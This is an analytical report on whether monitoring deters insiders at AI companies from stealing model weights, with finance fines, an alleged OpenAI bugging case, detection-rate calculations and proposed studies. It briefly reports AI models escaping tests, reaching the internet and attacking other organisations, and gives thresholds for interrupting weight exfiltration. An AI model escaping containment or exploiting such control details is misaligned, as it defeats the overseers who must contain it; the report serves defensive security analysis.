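### Business messages in finance

American finance is the closest large-scale case of professionals using unrecorded channels at work. US rules require securities firms to keep their staff's business messages so that regulators can inspect them. In December 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) because its staff had for years discussed business in text messages, WhatsApp chats and personal email that the bank had not kept. Some supervisors responsible for enforcing the rule had done the same. The regulators then pursued the rest of the industry,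 and the largest SEC settlements in the table below covered more than a dozen firms at once.

| Date | Regulator | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC and CFTC | JPMorgan | $200 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| September 2022 | CFTC | 11 | $710 million |
| August 2024 | SEC | 26 | $393 million |
| January 2025 | SEC | 12 | $63 million |

By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, and the CFTC had imposed more than $1 billion. The SEC was more lenient with firms that came forward. In September 2024 it charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners but imposed no fine, because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and improved its compliance.

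The use of unrecorded channels was widespread among well-paid staff in a heavily regulated industry, who had valuable careers to lose. The settlements do not establish that recording drove them to those channels. Firms had to keep business messages long before these apps existed, so there was no moment when recording began and conversations moved to the apps. Over the same years, people in jobs with no such rule also took up messaging apps, many bankers began working from home during the pandemic with their own phones at hand, and clients often preferred to text.

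The regulators generally complained that the records were missing, not that the messages had concealed fraud. Some staff surely chose an unrecorded app because it was unrecorded, but others would have sent the same harmless message about a meeting on a recorded app if it had been as convenient. The settlements do not give the number of people in each group.

The penalties also can't show whether the problem was growing or shrinking, because their size depends on which firms regulators choose to pursue and how large those firms are. A better test would follow staff at several firms as each firm introduced a recorded version of a popular messaging app on a different date. If most unrecorded business messages disappeared without any new threat of punishment, convenience was the main reason staff had sent them.

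### The recorder at OpenAI

Some ways of collecting information leave no trace in computer session logs. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found a concealed audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 30 September. Meetings in the room often dealt with confidential research, product plans and the company's relations with government. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, who had no authority to attend those meetings, hid the device there.

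He has pleaded not guilty. The charge, intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Mint reports that his lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

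In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that about a week later, in a filing of 23 November, they described hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, many of them about what prosecutors said may be trade secrets. Prosecutors also alleged that he had frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

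The next day, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

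Even if every allegation is true, the case is not evidence that monitoring moved misconduct to another channel. Nothing made public suggests that Alfozan wanted the weights, or that he chose audio because OpenAI recorded what staff did on its computers. People discuss partnerships and strategy in meetings, so someone who wanted that information would have a reason to record meetings however well the company protected its servers.

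The US Department of Justice says that office cameras had filmed Alfozan near the conference room on several dates before staff found the device. If he did plant it, the cameras did not deter him, but they gave investigators evidence. NDTV reports that a court filing also alleges he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Unlike a conversation in a meeting room, those searches would have gone through company software that could record them.

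## Whether the evidence carries over to staff with access to model weights

There appears to be no published study of whether monitoring deters people from stealing model weights. Any prediction has to draw on studies of restaurant servers, fundraising callers, hospital staff, village officials and police officers, whose situations differ from an AI researcher's in ways that matter in Becker's model.

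### How the settings differ

| | Workplaces in the studies | Staff with access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Flagged theft of 15 cents an hour in the restaurants; about $41 a month for a caller with one suspicious pledge a week | Possibly millions of dollars for one theft |
| Frequency | A chance to offend on most shifts | One complete copy is enough |
| Skill | Probably little knowledge of how the checks worked | Some may build or maintain the systems that record them |
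| Alternative jobs | Varied; some callers expected to find equivalent work easily | Competitors want experienced researchers, but may not want a known thief |
| Reversibility | The employer can withhold a bonus, recover cash or absorb the loss | Nobody can recall a copy |

The frequency of misconduct matters because a caller who keeps inventing pledges risks detection every time, while someone who copies a set of weights once faces that risk only once.

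Skill matters because staff who understand a monitoring system can estimate the chance of detection more accurately. Restaurant servers may have thought the new software detected much more than it did. An engineer who knows how many people review recordings is less likely to make that mistake.

The effect of alternative jobs on deterrence is harder to predict. Researchers whom other companies would hire have less to fear from dismissal, but those with valuable shares in their current company could lose much more than a salary.

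Companies can also struggle to establish who did what. In July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. A company that finds a suspicious transfer in its records may therefore have to work out whether the employee, an intruder or an AI agent made it. That takes time, and a guilty employee can blame an intruder or an agent.

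The hospital trial of warning emails is the closest match on some of these points. Its subjects misused authorised access to read computer records, and this could not be undone afterwards, but none of them stood to gain millions of dollars.

### Convenience violations, opportunistic theft and planned theft

The evidence carries over best to engineers who break a rule to save time, because they gain little from it and have many chances to learn whether anyone notices. A message from the security team soon after a violation would probably reduce repeat violations. The reduction might be smaller than in the hospital, where one email could stop an employee from repeatedly looking up the same patient.

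The evidence carries over only in part for opportunistic theft. The restaurant software reduced flagged theft by about a fifth, mostly among people who kept their jobs. At an AI company, the greater worry is someone preparing to leave, like Linwei Ding, who founded his own company while still employed at Google. None of the better experiments covers people in that position.

Opportunistic misconduct can also occur where a company has not thought to look. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives access to a model. They then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April 2026, and the route stayed open for several weeks.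 The contractors reportedly ran the models rather than copying their weights, but the case shows that a company can learn of insider misconduct from outsiders. Staff who hear of such a case may think they are less likely to be caught.

Hardly any of the evidence carries over to planned theft. The studies with comparison groups covered small, repeated offences, and the espionage files have no comparison group. Becker's model can at least be used to work out what monitoring would have to achieve.

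### A theft worth $5 million

Suppose an insider could sell a copy of the weights for $5 million (G) and would lose $2 million (L) in pay, shares, reputation and liberty if punished. Assume the insider is indifferent to risk and that detection always leads to punishment.

If the company detects the theft only after the copy has left, the thief keeps the money. The expected profit is

G − p × L

A thief who gains $5 million and loses $2 million if caught comes out $3 million ahead even if detection is certain. The break-even probability of detection is the gain divided by the loss (G/L), or 250%, so no detection rate can deter this person unless the loss exceeds $5 million.

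If detection stops the transfer, a thief who is caught has nothing to sell. The expected profit is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative once p exceeds G / (G + L), which is 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance of detection (p) | Expected profit if detection comes afterwards | Expected profit if detection stops the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.8 million | $4.3 million |
| 50% | $4.0 million | $1.5 million |
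| 71.4% | $3.6 million | $0 |
| 90% | $3.2 million | −$1.3 million |
| 100% | $3.0 million | −$2.0 million |

Each extra percentage point of detection reduces the thief's expected payoff by $20,000 if detection doesn't interrupt the theft and by $70,000 if it does, because interruption takes away the gain as well as imposing the loss. Interruption also protects the company from people it fails to deter. If the chance of interruption is 71%, about seven in ten of their attempts will fail.

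Real monitoring would detect some thefts in time and others too late. Even if the company eventually detected every theft, it would have to stop more than 60% of them before the copy was complete to make this theft unprofitable.

Reviewing a small random sample of recordings cannot come close to 71%. A company would need automatic checks on every transfer, and staff with the authority to stop one at any hour. Slowing transfers also helps. If the weights fill two terabytes and reviewers look at every suspicious session within two weeks, they will catch a transfer before all the weights have been copied out only if the outgoing connection carries less than about 1.65 megabytes a second.

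One purpose of the limits on outgoing data that RAND recommended is to make the theft of model weights slow enough to detect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had introduced preliminary limits and expected to lower them until an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed.

The 71% depends entirely on the invented figures. With a gain of $500,000 and the same loss, even detection afterwards would deter the thief once p exceeded 25%, and interruption would do so once p exceeded 20%. The model also leaves out conscience, which would stop most people however large the gain, and threats from a foreign government, which could make someone go ahead despite an expected loss.

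### What AI companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they control access to weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI also limits how quickly authorised staff can use the interfaces to the weights. It screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors internal activity for anomalies that could be early signs of a threat.

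By March 2024, OpenAI was advertising for someone to lead its work on insider risk. The duties included combining data from different sources to detect threats, investigating suspicious activity and overseeing controls against data loss.

In 2025, Anthropic employees who needed access to model weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically. Anthropic also kept central security logs, analysed them automatically and set up decoys to expose intruders.

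But the security standard these measures served did not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as people who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic was trying to stop other employees from reaching the weights.

Anthropic has since broadened its aims. The third version of its safety policy requires protection against insider threats, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, which is sensible because a senior executive may be able to approve access, change the rules and see the monitoring records.

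In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic set a goal of moving towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It aims to keep comprehensive central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. If that works, the company could review every record instead of a sample, though it would still have to sort out the false alarms.

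Anthropic removed some details from the public version of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. Staff can therefore learn about the planned monitoring, as they must if it is to deter them, but a would-be thief among them also learns more than an outsider would.

In these documents, neither company says how many people have access to model weights, what share of their sessions anyone reviews, or what the usual penalty for a violation is. An outsider therefore cannot estimate the chance of punishment, and the documents give no evidence of what staff think that chance is.

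OpenAI made two changes in August 2026 that are relevant to security review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems sort almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reduced permanent access rights and was improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. OpenAI made the second set of changes mainly to contain its AI models, but a human thief could also use permanent access rights.

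Monitoring AI models is a separate practice from monitoring staff, and OpenAI has published far more about it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company trains, isolates and watches models that might act without permission. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in one September incident, OpenAI's system flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These times show that a company can respond quickly to activity on its own systems, but not how quickly OpenAI would notice an employee copying a file.

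Monitoring of staff partly overlaps with monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI monitors internal use of Codex, its coding agent, so a system meant to monitor the agent may also detect when an employee asks it to do something forbidden.

The Reuters investigation of November 2026 gives a less reassuring account of access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages.

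OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Both accounts could be accurate. If so, a dishonest employee at OpenAI would have found research ideas much easier to reach than weights, and evidence about how well weights are protected would be a poor guide to how well everything else is. One of Reuters' sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

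The law requires little of AI companies beyond what they commit to in their own published plans. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* examines laws in California, New York and Illinois. Only California's SB 53 was in effect at the time. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but sets no minimum standard. Developers must also send regular reports to a state office, but these are confidential. From January 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

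### Unusual research and lawful disclosure

Software that looks for anomalies will flag unusual behaviour, and good research is often unusual. Someone investigating a safety problem may run a model in strange ways or read another team's code. If each of 200 researchers has a 2% chance every week of doing something legitimate that the software flags, there will be about 208 false alarms a year. Researchers who have to explain themselves may start to prefer projects that nobody will question.

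Evidence that this happens at AI companies is hard to find. Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis found no average effect of monitoring on performance, but an average across many occupations is weak evidence about originality in research. Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes a project to test how much extreme security would reduce productivity. Anthropic built prototypes and ran workloads in them, but its October update gives no figure for the effect on productivity. The project also concerned isolated networks and similar restrictions, not staff monitoring.

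Monitoring could do more harm by discouraging people from reporting danger. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked other organisations, two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible, and the two employees said the company added no security measures. The public learned of the warnings only because the New York Times saw the messages.

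Under Becker's model, monitoring may deter such disclosures more easily than it deters theft. Suppose an employee would give up $50,000 to see a danger made public, and would lose $1 million in pay and shares if the company identified and dismissed them. The employee stays silent once the chance of identification exceeds 5%. New monitoring that raises that chance from 3% to 10% would therefore prevent this disclosure, but would have little effect on the thief with $5 million to gain.

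Employees still talk to reporters, which shows only that monitoring does not silence everyone. The newspaper articles, like the files on convicted spies, leave out people who considered acting and decided against it.

American law protects some disclosures. SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not to journalists. Federal trade-secret law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it would not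 help someone who reveals a practice that is dangerous but legal.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Comprehensive recording could remove that anonymity, because a log of who opened the reporting form would identify the person who used it. A company that wants such reports could leave the form out of its records and require an independent person's approval before managers search an employee's activity.

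OpenAI has made some disclosures easier by letting any employee flag a suspected incident involving an AI model (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*). It promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It is less clear that this would help an employee whose complaint concerns an executive's decision rather than a model's behaviour.

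### Why counting thefts does not work

Serious thefts of model weights are probably too rare for a company to judge its monitoring by whether they occur. If 200 people have access and the rate is one theft per 1,000 person-years, there would be one theft every five years on average.

Suppose a company that averages one theft every five years announces new monitoring and then goes five years without a theft. If the monitoring had no effect, the chance of this would be about 37% (e^−1, using the Poisson distribution for rare events). If monitoring had halved the rate, the chance would be about 61%. Five years without a theft are therefore only weak evidence that the monitoring worked.

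If a company has recorded no thefts in 1,000 person-years, the highest true rate reasonably compatible with that record is about 0.3% per person per year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no thefts would be 5% (e^(−1,000r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.003). A company with 200 staff would then expect three thefts every five years. This limit also assumes that the company would have noticed every theft.

A direct comparison would take too long. Researchers would need about 47,000 person-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in thefts from one per 1,000 person-years to one per 2,000, at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 people in each group, the study would take about 235 years.

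Minor violations are common enough to study. Suppose 10% of staff normally break an access rule over some period, and monitoring reduces this to 5%. With the same statistical standards, researchers would need about 435 people in each group, or 870 in total, which is more than four times the 200 staff in this example. If 40% normally broke the rule and monitoring halved that, 82 people in each group would be enough. A company that size should therefore study the rules that people break most often.

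These figures assume that each person's behaviour is independent. In practice, colleagues talk, so a company would do better to assign whole teams to each group, and people on the same team tend to behave alike. The required number then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the size of a team and r is the correlation between teammates' behaviour. For teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each group needs about 631 people instead of 435.

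### Studies that companies could run

A company that plans to introduce monitoring anyway could do so team by team, in random order. Teams still waiting would serve as a comparison, as the restaurants did before they adopted the software. The company could first send every team the same reminder of the rules, then tell each team about the monitoring only when its turn came. The reminder would then be unlikely to explain differences between teams.

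The study would also need a measure of misconduct that does not change when the monitoring starts. Many companies already keep basic access logs. Analysts could apply one fixed set of rules to every team's logs, before and after the change, without knowing which teams were under the new monitoring. Access to decoy files would provide a second measure. To detect harm from the monitoring, the company could count reports of safety concerns and survey researchers anonymously about work they had avoided.

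A company with too few staff could pool its results with others. The design that needs 631 people in each group would take seven companies with 200 suitable staff each. Seven is a lot, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published policies for managing severe risks from their models. The participating companies would all have to define a violation in the same way, and each would have to randomise its own teams so that differences between companies did not distort the result. Pooling would not make the study of thefts practical, because even twelve companies with 200 people each would need about 39 years.

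Competitors would hesitate to share records of their employees' misconduct, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a partial precedent. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to some of their most capable internal models. METR was assessing AI agents' behaviour, not that of staff, but the exercise shows that rival companies will sometimes entrust sensitive information to the same outsider. Regulators could also fill this role. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that developers send indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence and leave them out of public summaries.

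None of these studies would show whether monitoring deters planned theft, but a company can test how often its monitoring would interrupt a theft. It could ask trusted staff to try to transfer a harmless file as large as the weights, without warning the people who handle alerts. If those people stopped all nine of nine independent attempts, a true interruption rate of 71% or less would be unlikely, since the chance of stopping all nine at that rate is below 5%. A real thief might use a method the testers had not tried. A high interruption rate would also deter only people who believed the company could achieve it, so the company would have to ask its staff how likely they thought a theft was to be stopped in time.
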